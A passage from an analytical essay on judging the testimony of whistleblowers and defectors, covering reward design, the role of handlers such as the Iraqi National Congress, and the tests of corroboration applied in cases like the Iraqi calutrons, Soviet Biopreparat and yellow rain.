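Most sources have several motives. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, tried to find out how common each motive is. They drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of well-known whistleblowers, one kept by the Government Accountability Project, an American whistleblower support group, and the other by Wikipedia. They spent 90 minutes to three hours per case filling in 58 fields, mostly from interviews and newspaper reports.

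Whistleblowers have an obvious reason to describe their motives as noble. Beri and Baker therefore compared several people's accounts of each case and considered what colleagues who had kept quiet stood to gain or lose. They marked a motive as unclear when the evidence was thin:

| Motive | Present | Absent | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | 26 | 0 | 4 |
| Grudge | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Money | 8 | 22 | 0 |
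| Protection or anonymity | 8 | 19 | 3 |
| Social status | 1 | 19 | 10 |

At least six people must have had both a moral motive and a grudge, since the two groups add up to 36 in a sample of 30. An investigator who took resentment as a sign of dishonesty would have wrongly distrusted a third of the sample. Money may have been the only motive in one case, that of Harry Markopolos, an outside analyst who correctly warned the US financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), that Bernard Madoff's investment fund was a fraud. The SEC failed to act on his warnings for years.

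The sample contains only people who succeeded in exposing wrongdoing, so it cannot show which motives go with truthful claims. Testing whether apparent conscience is a sign of honesty would also require knowing how often fabricators seem conscientious. Al-Janabi, for example, eventually said that he had lied to help bring down a dictator.

Beri and Baker acknowledge this problem, and also that their sample favours famous cases. Only four of the 30 sought anonymity, probably because anonymous whistleblowers seldom become famous. The moral figure may be too high, since reporters tend to write kindly about people who turned out to be right. Beri and Baker think their precautions dealt with this. They cite a 2010 study by Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues in which pharmaceutical whistleblowers gave integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives, even though their lawsuits could make them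 rich, but that study also relied on whistleblowers' descriptions of themselves.

The figure for money is probably too low for cases where governments offer rewards, because only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them.

### How rewards affect true and false reports

Rewards seem to bring insiders forward. Beri and Baker cite Niklas Wallmeier's 2023 review of experiments, which found that people are more likely to report wrongdoing when they can earn money by doing so. The review found conflicting evidence on whether payment weakens people's moral reasons for reporting.

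Rewards can also attract false reports. Beri and Baker, drawing on a model by the economist Yehonatan Givati, argue that the number of false reports matters less than how often they succeed. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a guilty company has a probability *p* of paying a fine *F*, and an innocent one has a probability *q* of paying it because of a false report. Obeying the law then saves a company, on average:

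(*p* − *q*) × *F*

Suppose the fine is $100 million, and the chance of being fined is 40 per cent for a guilty company (*p*) and 5 per cent for an innocent one (*q*). Obeying the law then cuts a company's expected fine by $35 million. If a reward raises *p* to 60 per cent but also raises *q* to 40 per cent, the authorities catch more of the guilty, but obeying the law cuts the expected fine by only $20 million, so companies have more reason to break it. Similarly, a state under sanctions gains little by disarming if it expects the sanctions to continue either way.

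Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2018), in *Whistleblower Protection*, tested something similar in a laboratory, using protection from dismissal instead of cash. Participants played employers who could break the rules, employees who could report them, and prosecutors who had to pay to investigate. Some employees had low productivity, so their employers wanted to dismiss them anyway. In one version of the game nobody had protection, while in another any employee who filed a report was safe from dismissal, even if the report was false.

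| | No protection | Protection for any report |
|---|---|---|
| Low-productivity employees who reported real misconduct | 76% | 97% |
| Low-productivity employees who reported misconduct that had not occurred | 23% | 81% |
| High-productivity employees who reported real misconduct | 64% | 89% |
| High-productivity employees who reported misconduct that had not occurred | 14% | 38% |
| Prosecutors who investigated after a report | 93% | 65% |

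Without protection, low-productivity employees were about 3.3 times as likely to report a guilty employer as an innocent one. Protection reduced that ratio to 1.2, which made their reports almost worthless as evidence. Prosecutors sensibly investigated fewer reports, and employers broke the rules no less often than before.

In a further version, employees received protection only if an investigation confirmed the misconduct. They made far fewer false claims than when any report protected them, and employers broke the rules less. Employees were still more willing to report real misconduct than when they had no protection. This is good evidence that the condition attached to a benefit matters, though the game was simpler than real life in that investigations always uncovered misconduct and liars faced no penalty.

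### The SEC's tips and awards

The largest set of figures on paid informants comes from the SEC, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects when their original information leads to a successful case with penalties above $1 million. It received about 27,000 tips in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Two people sent about 12,000 of them, and the same two had sent more than 14,000 of the roughly 25,000 tips the year before. Excluding those two people's tips, the total rose from fewer than 11,000 to about 15,000.

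In fiscal 2025 the SEC awarded over $60 million to 48 people and turned down 275. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, suggests that closer scrutiny of claims may partly explain why the total was so much lower than in earlier years. The total has since recovered somewhat. Smoak's *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (2026) reports 65 awards worth more than $158 million in the latest year, though she still considers the agency stingy.

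Many of the unpaid tips may have been true but too vague to use, or about violations too small to qualify, and awards often come years after the tip. In fiscal 2025 the SEC barred five people from the program under a rule against repeated frivolous claims for awards, such as claims to money from cases with no plausible connection to the person's tip. Filing such a claim is different from inventing a fraud, and the SEC report gives no count of knowingly false tips.

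A reward program requires a lot of sorting. Beri and Baker cite an estimate that only 30 to 50 people handle the SEC's tips. An intelligence service would receive far fewer reports about secret weapons, but each could take much longer to check.

Unfounded reports may also have some value. *Do Meritless Whistleblower Claims Hurt Companies and Shareholders?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) suggests that they may prompt auditors and directors to watch a company's accounts more closely. A false report about a weapons program could likewise send inspectors to a site they should have visited anyway, but this helps only if the report does not lead to war first.

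### The 2002 offer to Iraqi scientists

In October 2002 Senator Joseph Biden introduced a bill offering US permanent residence to up to 500 Iraqi weapons scientists, along with their families, in return for reliable information. The Senate passed it in November, but it never became law. Also in November, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to interview Iraqis abroad and to help their families leave.

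The case for the bill was strong. Iraqi scientists knew that talking could get them and their relatives killed, and few would have spoken freely without a safe place to go. But the bill would have rewarded the truth only to the extent that American officials could recognise it. In 2002 an honest scientist would probably have told them that Iraq had destroyed its weapons years earlier. Many analysts would have taken this as further evidence of concealment, so a scientist desperate to get his children out would have had reason to describe a hidden arsenal instead.

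The offer would have been safer if it had explicitly covered information that weapons no longer existed. A scientist could then have earned residence by leading inspectors to the remains of destroyed warheads or the records of who destroyed them. Inspectors could have checked this evidence, and it would have helped settle the most important question, whether the weapons still existed.

### Designing rewards that favour the truth

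Paying only after confirmation makes lying less profitable. An intelligence service that does this should pay only for facts it did not already have, because otherwise a source can earn money by agreeing with the questioner. But honest insiders may go unpaid if an investigation fails. The SEC report describes a whistleblower who greatly helped an investigation but received nothing, because the agency had not collected any money by the time of its final order. A defector from a closed country could wait years for payment, since nobody may be able to search the site and the government may move the equipment as soon as it notices the defector is gone. A small fixed allowance for living costs would ease the wait without rewarding new claims.

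Rewarding sources for coming forward first causes a related problem, because sources who hurry have less time to check their facts. The US Justice Department, for example, runs a pilot program that pays only for information the government does not yet have, and Debevoise notes that this encourages employees to go to the department before telling their companies. Early reports are still valuable when evidence might disappear.

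**Separating protection from testimony** means deciding asylum by who the person is and what danger they face, not by how alarming their story is. Officials would tell the source at the start that the decision will be the same even if the program turns out to have closed. This removes much of the reason to embellish, but a source could still invent the job that put them in danger, so officials would have to verify their employment first. Unlike the laboratory rule, which protected anyone who filed a report, this approach would give the source nothing for filing one.

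Many insiders, however, are in danger only because they speak. They need a promise of protection before they talk, but once a service has guaranteed their safety, it loses some of its power to persuade them to continue. Ordinary whistleblower law may not protect them. Bigus and Momsen point out that Germany's 2023 law excludes national security matters and most classified information, exclusions that would cover almost everything a weapons scientist knows.

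Some laws already penalize people who knowingly make false claims. Under the American False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue companies that defraud the government, a person who brings a false case in bad faith may have to pay the accused company's costs if the government did not join the case. In Germany, a whistleblower who knowingly makes a false report can face damages and criminal charges. Such penalties should apply only where the authorities can prove that the source knew the claim was false, since someone may have cleared a building that inspectors find empty. Even then, a frightened engineer might reasonably doubt that officials would distinguish a lie from a claim made in good faith, particularly if the government he has accused holds the evidence.

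Excluding wrongdoers from rewards would deter informants even more in weapons cases, because those who know most about a secret weapons program have usually helped to run it. The False Claims Act denies payment to anyone who planned and initiated the fraud, and the Justice Department's pilot excludes anyone involved in the crime. Both rules stop people from profiting from their own offences. The SEC can instead reduce an award, as it did in four cases in fiscal 2025 because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it.

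Harsh penalties also make it harder for a source to take back a lie. Someone who exaggerated in the first week to get a bed and a hearing may want to correct the account in the third, but is unlikely to if it means prison or deportation. A service could let sources correct their statements without penalty for a fixed period, and issue no reports until that period ends.

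## Handlers: the people and agencies who present the source

Officials who decide whether to believe a defector often never meet the person. They read reports from a handler, who may gain more from the story than the source does. A refugee engineer might get a residence permit, while the exile group that introduced him might get a monthly budget, foreign recognition or an invasion it has lobbied for. Rules about the source's reward do not restrain the handler, so investigators have to assess both the source and the handler.

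### How a handler can alter the evidence

A handler can mislead officials without lying, by choosing which sources they hear. Suppose an exile group interviews 40 weapons engineers, and 36 know of no current program. If the group presents only the other four, officials hear four insiders agree that a program exists. Even skilful questioning of those four will not reveal the other 36. Officials would have to ask how many people the group interviewed and why it turned the rest away.

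Coaching by a handler changes the source's account. A handler may tell a source which subjects interest foreign officials, supply technical terms, or remove a contradiction before the first official interview. A handler who also translates can turn "I heard" into "I saw". If the handler refuses officials access to the source, they have little chance of noticing these changes.

Handlers have different motives, and only a hostile state that sends a false defector necessarily intends to deceive. Exile groups usually want a foreign government to act against the government of their home country, so they benefit from alarming reports. A liaison service may not care about the conclusion, but it wants to protect its source and be useful to an ally that can give it other intelligence in return. It may therefore keep foreign officers away from the source, as Germany did with Curveball. A government's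 own collectors want their reports to matter, and an officer who has found a source with rare access has a stake in that source being genuine.

### The Iraqi National Congress's collection program

A 1998 American law authorised money for exile groups that wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein, including Chalabi's Iraqi National Congress (INC). The State Department gave the INC's foundation nearly $33 million between March 2000 and September 2003, according to the congressional auditors' report *Issues Affecting Funding of Iraqi National Congress Support Foundation* (GAO, 2004). This money also paid for offices, a newspaper and a satellite television station, so the total does not show how much the United States spent on defectors.

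The *Review of the United States Government's Relationship with the Iraqi National Congress*, a heavily censored 2008 report by the Department of Defense Inspector General, describes the INC's intelligence work. From March 2001 the State Department paid the INC to collect information from a network of sources in Iraq, on subjects such as human rights abuses and war crimes. The INC also introduced defectors, whom American agencies helped to debrief. It published what it collected through its own newspaper, radio and television, so it was both gathering intelligence and campaigning with it.

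The State Department could not tell whether the program was any good, because it was not an intelligence agency and the INC refused to show department officials the program's materials. In May 2002 the department decided to stop paying for it, but the deputy national security adviser did not want to lose one of the few sources on Iraq when the United States might soon be at war there. The Pentagon took over the program, and its intelligence agency, the DIA, signed an agreement with the INC that October. The payments were $335,000 a month when the government stopped them, according to Democracy Now!'s *U.S. Cuts Funding to Iraqi Exiles in INC* (2004).

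The National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy, allowed INC staff to attend the debriefings. Senior staff of the Senate Armed Services Committee objected that this might taint the sources' testimony. The program's managers also disliked the policy, but they had orders to accept it and planned some safeguards. The objection was sound, because a defector who depends on an exile group for housing or work will hesitate to contradict its story in front of its officers.

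American officials also knew that other governments might be using the group. According to one assessment, Iran had penetrated the INC "like a sieve" and Chalabi was passing information to the Iranians. The Inspector General concluded that the DIA should have assigned enough counterintelligence staff after such a warning but did not.

### What the INC's defectors supplied

*The Intelligence Value of the Iraqi National Congress* (Orton, 2019) summarises the Senate Intelligence Committee's account of these defectors one by one. Orton is sympathetic to the INC, but several of the cases he describes reflect poorly on it.

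The clearest example of coaching is the Iraqi major whom Powell later cited in his speech. DIA officers who debriefed him in February 2002 soon found he knew little about chemical weapons, though he seemed to know about missiles and mobile germ laboratories. They grew suspicious, but he passed a polygraph and they kept talking to him. In March he took part in a media event the INC had arranged, against the DIA's express instructions, and the agency broke off contact. It came to believe that the INC had coached him and declared him a fabricator in May.

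Another defector, a former captain living in the United States, gave American officials a less dramatic account than the one the INC had helped to publicise. Before any official reached him, the INC had introduced him to a journalist, whose article called him an "Iraqi terror school instructor". He told the CIA and the FBI that he had handled supplies for trainees at the Salman Pak camp and had taken no part in terrorism. He had seen foreign Arabs training there but did not know whether any belonged to al-Qaeda. He went to work with the INC in March 2002 but had left by December, disillusioned and complaining of its "hollow promises of meaningful employment".

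A third man gave good information on Iraqi military sites and conventional weapons, and investigators confirmed much of it after the invasion. According to Orton, he made clear that he was only guessing about weapons of mass destruction, and the DIA then circulated its analysts' inferences as his own statements. He appears to be the defector behind a claim in the October 2002 estimate that Iraq might be building a new nuclear facility. If so, the DIA was not solely at fault. Kerr, in *Senate Intel Panel Releases Two Iraq Reports*, writes that the CIA and the DIA came to believe this defector had never visited the facility, and that some officials suspected someone else had told him about it. The Iraq Survey Group found no sign of nuclear work there.

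The DIA recognized one fabrication immediately. In early February 2003, a supposed nuclear engineer could not discuss advanced mathematics and described types of reactor that do not exist. When questions flustered him, he went to the bathroom and came back with new facts. On one of these trips he seemed to be reading notes. The DIA ended contact and issued no reports from him.

In 2003 the DIA reviewed the information supplied by the INC's defectors. *US paid $1m for 'useless intelligence' from Chalabi* (Buncombe, 2003) reports the agency's conclusion that no more than a third of it was potentially useful, and that most of those leads had produced nothing when followed up. According to officials quoted by OODA Loop (2003), several defectors had invented or exaggerated their credentials. An INC spokesman angrily rejected the review, arguing that because the INC was an umbrella organisation,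 the DIA was in effect dismissing everything that any Iraqi opposition group had supplied.

The review seems too harsh on the INC's information about other subjects. Orton quotes later DIA judgements that the group's reporting on Saddam's security services was largely accurate and that its help in locating hospitals to be spared from bombing was "highly useful". The difference between this and its weapons reporting fits the group's incentives. The INC wanted the invasion to succeed, and troops would soon discover a mistake about a hospital. A false report about a hidden weapons plant might help bring about the invasion, and nobody could check it until afterwards.

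### Why two investigations disagreed about the INC

In September 2006 the Senate committee published a report on the intelligence agencies' use of information from the INC. According to the Office of Senator Rockefeller (2006), the committee's senior Democrat, its main judgements were that the INC had tried to influence American policy by supplying false information through defectors, and that the agencies had made a serious error by using such information to support key assessments.

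The Silberman–Robb commission had apparently concluded the opposite a year earlier. In a passage quoted on the website 911plus, it reported that postwar CIA investigations had found that the INC's sources "had a minimal impact on pre-war assessments". But the commission accepted most of the facts that later troubled the Senate committee. The October 2002 estimate had used two INC sources, one on mobile germ laboratories and one on the nuclear facility, and the agencies later judged both to be fabricators. The CIA had also concluded that the INC was directing the source on the nuclear facility.

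Much of the disagreement about the INC's influence comes from measuring it in different ways. Curveball supplied almost everything in the estimate about mobile laboratories, so the agencies would probably have reached the same conclusion without the major whom the INC presented. By that measure, the INC made little difference. The committee's majority instead considered whether false INC information had supported important judgements, and found that it had. Both findings can be correct, because a second false witness may leave a conclusion unchanged but make analysts more confident in it.

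There was also a partisan split. *C.I.A. Said to Find No Hussein Link to Terror Chief*, a New York Times article, reports that the committee's Republican chairman, Pat Roberts, and four other Republicans signed a dissent stating that INC information had "played little role" in judgements about Iraq's weapons. They had a political interest in this conclusion, but the CIA investigators behind the commission's finding had no obvious interest of that kind. According to Orton, the CIA had feuded with Chalabi for years and had tried to blame him for Curveball, so its finding that his group had mattered little is more credible than it would be from an ally of his.

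Neither investigation established how much the INC influenced the decision to go to war, because the group did not pass its information only through intelligence agencies. Kerr describes an INC memorandum from June 2002 that named officials in the offices of the defense secretary and the vice president as recipients of its information. A White House paper that September cited an INC defector as evidence of Iraqi weapons programs. Rockefeller (2006), in *Intelligence Committee Phase II Report*, complained that the committee's majority had voted down requests to investigate this direct route to policymakers. The INC also took defectors to journalists. Buncombe quotes an email in which Judith Miller of The New York Times wrote that Chalabi had provided most of her newspaper's front-page exclusives on Iraqi weapons.

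It is harder to tell whether the INC's leaders knew the stories were false. Muhammad al-Zubaidi, a former member, said the group had deliberately exaggerated defectors' accounts to draw the United States into war, according to The Daily Star's *Defectors' reports on WMD embellished* (2004). But he had broken with the group in April 2003 and may have wanted to damage it. Orton, by contrast, quotes a passage, apparently from the Republicans' separate views, stating that there was no indication that the INC's sources had lied. That is difficult to reconcile with the major's case. The CIA's conclusion that the INC directed the other defector is stronger evidence of manipulation than al-Zubaidi's statement, though a group can direct a source towards a story that it believes.

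### Britain's new source in September 2002

Britain's Secret Intelligence Service (SIS, or MI6) made a serious mistake with a source of its own. In September 2002 it had few sources in Iraq, and the British government was preparing a public dossier on Iraqi weapons. On 11 and 23 September SIS issued reports from a new source whom it was still testing. *Was Iraq War intelligence influenced by a film?* (Kermode, 2016) reports that the source claimed Iraq had produced the nerve agents VX, sarin and soman at Al-Yarmuk and loaded them into various containers, including "linked hollow glass spheres".

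The first report helped assure the dossier's drafters that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological agents. Richard Dearlove, the head of SIS, briefed Tony Blair on it in person. John Chilcot's Iraq Inquiry later concluded that this urgent intervention gave added weight to a report that nobody had properly evaluated. SIS also kept the report from defence intelligence specialists who doubted the dossier's wording and could have judged whether the claims made technical sense. Robin Butler's inquiry criticised that decision in 2004.

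Early in October, a reader of the second report told SIS that chemical munitions did not normally contain glass. The film *The Rock* (1996) had wrongly shown nerve agents in glass beads. The resemblance was a good reason to question the source again and warn the report's other readers, though it did not prove that the source had copied the film. The inquiry found no evidence that SIS told the original readers of the doubts before April 2003, by which time the invasion had begun. Even then, SIS saw no reason to dismiss most of the material. The source proved false, and SIS eventually withdrew the reports.

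The chance to give ministers the information they most needed, less than two weeks before the dossier came out, could explain SIS's mistake even if it did not want a war. Secrecy about a promising source is reasonable, but the people at the top saw these claims while some of those best able to find a flaw did not.

### States that send false defectors

A government may send a false defector to mislead an enemy, to discredit a real defector, or to learn from the interrogators' questions what the enemy already knows. It may prefer to deceive a real defector before he leaves, for example by letting him overhear a false story that he will then repeat sincerely.

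PR Watch's *Who's Fooling Whom?* reports that when troops failed to find Iraq's weapons in 2003, American officials suspected Baghdad of sending double agents posing as defectors and feeding false tips to real ones. The United States began to interview its former Iraqi sources again, according to Democracy Now!'s *US Suspects It Received False Iraq Arms Tips*. Even before the war, State Department officials had worried that some of the Iraqi National Congress's defectors might be Iraqi double agents, according to The Vindicator's *Source wasn't trusted*.

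There is little support for the theory that Baghdad ran a large deception campaign through defectors. Iraq wanted sanctions lifted, so tales of hidden weapons would mostly have harmed it. Its leaders might still have wanted to frighten neighbours such as Iran, but a 2006 CIA study that Kerr describes found no evidence of a concerted effort to maintain the illusion of such weapons for that purpose. This does not rule out government control of individual defectors.

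Iran had a better motive, since it wanted Saddam gone. Chalabi sent defectors to at least eight Western intelligence services before the war, according to OODA Loop's *Suspicion of Chalabi Deception Intensifies* (2004), and American investigators were trying to find out whether Iran had secretly supported this. *Misinformed* (Ferguson, 2023) treats the spread of disinformation to American intelligence and the press as a success for those who spread it as well as a failure by those who believed it. This is a useful way to view the INC's campaign, but it does not establish that Iran ran it, since Iranian agents inside the INC could have watched its defectors prepare their stories without having written them.

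### Natanz and Lavizan-3

An exile group's claims can be true even when the group has an obvious political motive. In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI), which opposes the Iranian government, announced that Iran had a secret nuclear site near Natanz. The IAEA quickly wrote to Iran to ask about it. The Institute for Science and International Security later noted that the allegation was true. Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant at the site. If inspectors had ignored the NCRI because it wanted the government to fall, they would have missed one of the most important disclosures about Iran's nuclear program.

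In February 2015 the group made a similar claim, that Iran had been enriching uranium since 2008 at an underground site in the suburbs of Tehran, which it called Lavizan-3. The Washington Times (2015) reported that the site supposedly used advanced centrifuges, and that nobody could immediately verify the claim. According to Fox News, the NCRI described a lift that went down several storeys to a 650-foot tunnel (about 200 metres) and four parallel halls, and presented what it said was a smuggled photograph of a lead-lined door a foot thick. The group demanded that the United States make its nuclear talks with Iran conditional on an immediate inspection.

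Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms control scholar, soon disputed this. In his introduction to *Background on False Lavizan-3 Story* (Baxter 2015), Lewis wrote that he and a colleague had found someone who had recently visited the site. It was a facility for making identity documents, as Iran had said. This is weaker evidence than a full inspection, because one visitor might not have seen every basement. But it is firsthand, and the NCRI's photograph could not by itself show what was behind the door, or even where the door was.

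The NCRI's success at Natanz made its next claim worth checking but could not confirm it. People remember a group's famous success more easily than its failures, so investigators should count all its specific claims, including those that inspectors could never resolve. They should also ask who supplied the information about Natanz. If another country's intelligence service gave it to the NCRI, investigators could learn little from the success about the group's own contacts in Iran.

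### Checks on a handler

The most useful check is to interview the source without the handler in the room. Investigators should bring their own interpreter and ask how the source met the handler, what the two discussed and whether anyone suggested changes to the account. If the handler refuses access, investigators should record the reason and test it. A liaison service may have a good reason, such as protecting the source's family, but the testimony should still carry less weight. Investigators should at least get the original-language transcripts so that a second translator can check the handler's translation.

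A record of payments and earlier contacts can reveal coaching. It should cover money, housing and job offers, as well as meetings with journalists, other defectors and foreign services. It should also include what investigators have told the handler. For example, an INC defector who described mobile laboratories might only have been repeating what the UN inspector Scott Ritter had told Chalabi in 1998.

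A second team should then question the source or examine the transcripts. Its members should not have recruited the source, and their budget and reputation should not depend on the result. A foreign intelligence agency did something like this with the INC's major. It interviewed him in December 2001, two months before the DIA did, and found him unreliable. Partly because of its report, the DIA declared him a fabricator even though he had passed the polygraph.

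Investigators should also ask what the handler would lose if the source proved false. The INC lost little at first. The DIA's poor review became public at the end of September 2003, and on 16 October the American government renewed its agreement with the group. The renewal was defensible because the INC was by then helping troops in Iraq, but it also meant that the group kept its contract despite its bad prewar information. A handler with more at stake may check a source more carefully before reporting. But once the report is out, the same stake gives the handler a reason to defend it, so the second team should also decide whether later doubts are serious enough to pass on.

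## Corroboration: what counts as independent support

Investigators who cannot fully trust either the source or the handler need independent evidence, but much of what analysts list as corroboration would be almost as likely if the testimony were false. Suppose an engineer says that a certain warehouse hides a germ plant, and a satellite photograph shows a warehouse at that spot. A liar who used to work there would also have named a real building, so the photograph does little to show whether the engineer is telling the truth.

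### Four kinds of evidence

The table ranks the usual kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest:

| What the evidence establishes | How a fabricator's story could fit it | What a failed check means |
|---|---|---|
| The place exists | The source worked nearby or saw it on a map. | Serious doubt, if the source gave an exact location |
| The source was there | People with real jobs can invent what happened at work. | The source has no first-hand knowledge. |
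| The design could work | An engineer would invent a machine that works. | At least that part of the account is wrong. |
| The forbidden work took place | Only if someone planted or misread the evidence | It depends on how good the search was. |

Checking the place, the job and the design is worthwhile because a failed check can quickly expose a liar. Passing is much weaker evidence that a story is true, and a story that passes one check will often pass the others. Al-Janabi's story passed all three for years, but these were not three independent confirmations, because together they showed little more than that he had once had a suitable job.

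Evidence of the forbidden work itself includes residue in a drain, production records, purchases with no plausible innocent use (such as Iraq's growth medium), and confessions by a government that gains nothing from them. Investigators still have to consider other explanations, because a trace of poison in a blood sample may come from a weapon, mouldy food or a contaminated laboratory flask.

### Tests of independence

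Circular reporting occurs when one account reaches analysts by several routes and they count it several times. An exile might tell his story to a newspaper and to a French official. The French government passes it to the British, who pass it to the Americans without naming the source. An American analyst who has also read the newspaper and the French report now has three reports from one witness.

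Analysts can check whether reports are independent by tracing each one back to the first person who claims to have seen or heard the thing. A liaison service may refuse to identify its source, but it can often say whether he is the same person as another source or has ever met him. Two different people may still not be independent if they had the same handler, lived in the same refugee camp or read the same article. If two sources make the same mistake, such as saying that a three-floor building has four floors, one probably got the story from the other, or both got it from a third person.

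Investigators should also list what newspapers and governments had published before the source's first interview, and what earlier questioners had revealed to the source. The most valuable details the source gives are those not on the list, such as the name of a night-shift foreman or a pipe that workers moved after a leak, but they count as corroboration only once somebody has checked them.

### Predictions and failed searches

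Testing a prediction is stricter than searching for facts that fit a defector's claim. Before anyone looks, investigators write down what should exist if the claim is true, where it should be, and what result would count against the claim. They do this first because almost any building can seem suspicious afterwards. If possible, the person who examines photographs of the site should not know what the defector said.

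Correct predictions support a defector's testimony more strongly when they are specific. In September 1991, UN inspectors in Baghdad went to the room where Iraq kept secret nuclear documents. A Pentagon official told the New York Times that a recent defector had tipped off the inspectors (*U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*, 1991). A fabricator would have been very unlikely to pick the right room by chance.

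A failed search counts against a claim to the extent that the search would have succeeded if the claim were true. Finding nothing is strong evidence against the claim if searchers would find a real plant nine times in ten, but weak evidence if they would find it only one time in ten. The chance of success depends on how exact the reported location was, how large the equipment is, how long the suspects had to move it and whether the searchers knew what to look for.

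### The Iraqi engineer and the calutrons, 1991

In the first nuclear inspections after the Gulf War, Iraqi staff helped inspectors find and measure the uranium that Iraq had declared. The IAEA Bulletin (1992) recalled that "the initial omens looked good", but this work confirmed only the declaration. During the first team's visit in May, an Iraqi fled the country and said that he had been an electrical engineer on a huge project to enrich uranium with magnets.

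The machine he described, a calutron, uses a magnet to bend a beam of charged uranium atoms. The lighter atoms, which bombs need, curve more sharply than the heavier ones, so the two kinds can be collected separately. The United States had used calutrons in the 1940s and found them slow and inefficient. According to the New York Times, American analysts had therefore discounted the idea that Iraq was using them and expected centrifuges instead. This made the engineer more believable, because a liar who took his story from the newspapers would probably have chosen centrifuges too. CNS's *Iraqi Nuclear Abstracts*, a collection of press summaries, includes several reports on Iraqi centrifuges from before he defected.

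His account also explained a puzzling site at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. Davis and Kay, who were among the inspectors in Iraq, report in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992) that military planners had thought Tarmiya might make centrifuges or missiles, but the first inspection ruled out both. The main building measured about 80 by 120 metres and had more than a hundred one-megawatt transformers beside it. Calutrons need enormous amounts of electricity, so the site fitted the engineer's account well, though it did not show that Iraq had installed any.

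If the defector was right, Iraq should also have had a large number of heavy round magnets. In May and early June, observers saw Iraqis repeatedly bury, dig up and move large circular objects near Tarmiya and the main nuclear research centre. On 23 June, guards kept inspectors out of a military camp where the inspectors could see boxed equipment. When the guards let them in three days later, the camp was empty. On 28 June, inspectors arrived unannounced at another base and, from a water tower, saw about 100 trucks leaving by the back. They photographed the convoy while Iraqi security men fired shots. Iraq then declared its enrichment work and provided drawings. Eight of a planned 70 separators were running at Tarmiya when the bombing began.

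About a week before the chase, a trade newsletter quoted a Western expert who said American satellites had detected none of the "fingerprints" of a large calutron plant. This was weak evidence against such a plant, because analysts had not expected calutrons, the main power line to Tarmiya ran underground, and the site had no air defences or rows of fences.

The convoy confirmed what the engineer had said about the method but not his estimate of the output, which was badly wrong. CNS records his claim that the calutrons had made 40 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, when American officials believed the figure was between 1 and 5 kilograms. Iraq declared that Tarmiya had produced about 600 grams, enriched to an average of 4 per cent. That contains some 24 grams of uranium-235, about 1,500 times less than 40 kilograms of weapons-grade material would. Iraq had reason to understate its output,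 but ISIS's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium*, written by a former inspector, notes that large amounts were not due until the mid-1990s.

### Pasechnik, Alibek and the Soviet germ program

Vladimir Pasechnik ran a Leningrad institute belonging to Biopreparat, the civilian cover for the Soviet biological weapons program. He defected to Britain in October 1989. According to The Times' *Vladimir Pasechnik* (2001), he revealed the program's colossal scale to the West for the first time. The British had little to compare his account with and, according to The Guardian (2001), treated it with caution at first.

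In January 1991 British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites. David Kelly, a British microbiologist on the visit, later wrote that technicians at one site admitted to working on smallpox and that officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute, the hosts passed off explosive test chambers as agricultural equipment. An explosive chamber for spreading germs has few peaceful uses, so finding one was much better evidence than finding a fermenter. The visitors found no finished weapons, but the hosts had more than a year after the defection to prepare.

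Ken Alibek, who had helped to receive the visitors on the Soviet side, defected to the United States in 1992 and confirmed Pasechnik's account. He could not have copied it from the British press, which had not named Pasechnik before January 1993, according to The Spectator (1993). Different governments also looked after the two men. Their accounts were still not fully independent, because the Americans may have known what Pasechnik had said and asked Alibek about it. Both men had also worked for Biopreparat and may have shared the same mistaken beliefs about the armed forces' part of the program.

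Two further kinds of evidence did not depend on defectors. Boris Yeltsin's government acknowledged the program in 1992 and said it had ended. Yeltsin had some interest in discrediting the communists, but the admission also exposed Russia to demands for inspections. Internal Soviet papers are stronger evidence, because officials writing secretly to each other had no reason to invent an illegal program. The National Security Archive's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) describes documents in which the leadership debated how to keep up the cover story while rejecting Western protests.

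None of this confirms everything Alibek said. His memoir, *Biohazard*, describes Biopreparat as an organisation with more than forty sites, which he was well placed to know as its deputy chief from 1988. He also suggested that the Red Army had used tularaemia, a disease carried by rodents, against German troops near Stalingrad in 1942. He was born in 1950 and based this on old medical records and a veteran's recollections. Eric Croddy and Sarka Krcalova argued in 2001 that a natural outbreak was more likely, because the disease was already common there and the war had wrecked public health. The Stalingrad claim may be right, but the proof that Biopreparat existed gives it almost no support.

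The largest gap in corroboration is still the military's own laboratories, which foreign inspectors never entered. Russia says it has no biological weapons stockpile or illegal program, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*. Testimony from two defectors who left in 1989 and 1992 cannot settle whether that is true today.

### Yellow rain

In September 1981 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, accused the Soviet Union's allies of attacking people in Laos and Cambodia with trichothecenes, poisons that certain moulds make. Many of the witnesses were refugees in Thailand from the Hmong, a highland people whom the CIA had recruited to fight the communists in Laos. They described aircraft dropping a yellow substance that fell like rain. Two American reports listed about 400 alleged attacks.

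The many witnesses to the alleged yellow rain attacks were less independent than their number suggested. Tucker (2001), in *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy*, notes that nearly all the accounts from Laos came from two refugee camps run by former officers of the Hmong army. When US Army doctors visited in 1979, their Hmong interpreters selected only people who said they had witnessed attacks, so the doctors did not hear from neighbours who had seen nothing. The American government described a typical set of symptoms, but Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson (1987), in *Yellow Rain*, found it in only 5 of 217 interviews.

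Starting in November 1983, a joint team from the Defense and State Departments re-interviewed some of the witnesses. One man had said he saw attacks on a village "with his own eyes". When the team asked how he could have done so while fighting in the distant jungle, he said others had told him about them. Another man described gassing when he was in a group but denied it when he was alone with the interviewer. The team also found a resistance leader who had lived for eight years on the mountain where most of the attacks supposedly took place and had never seen one.

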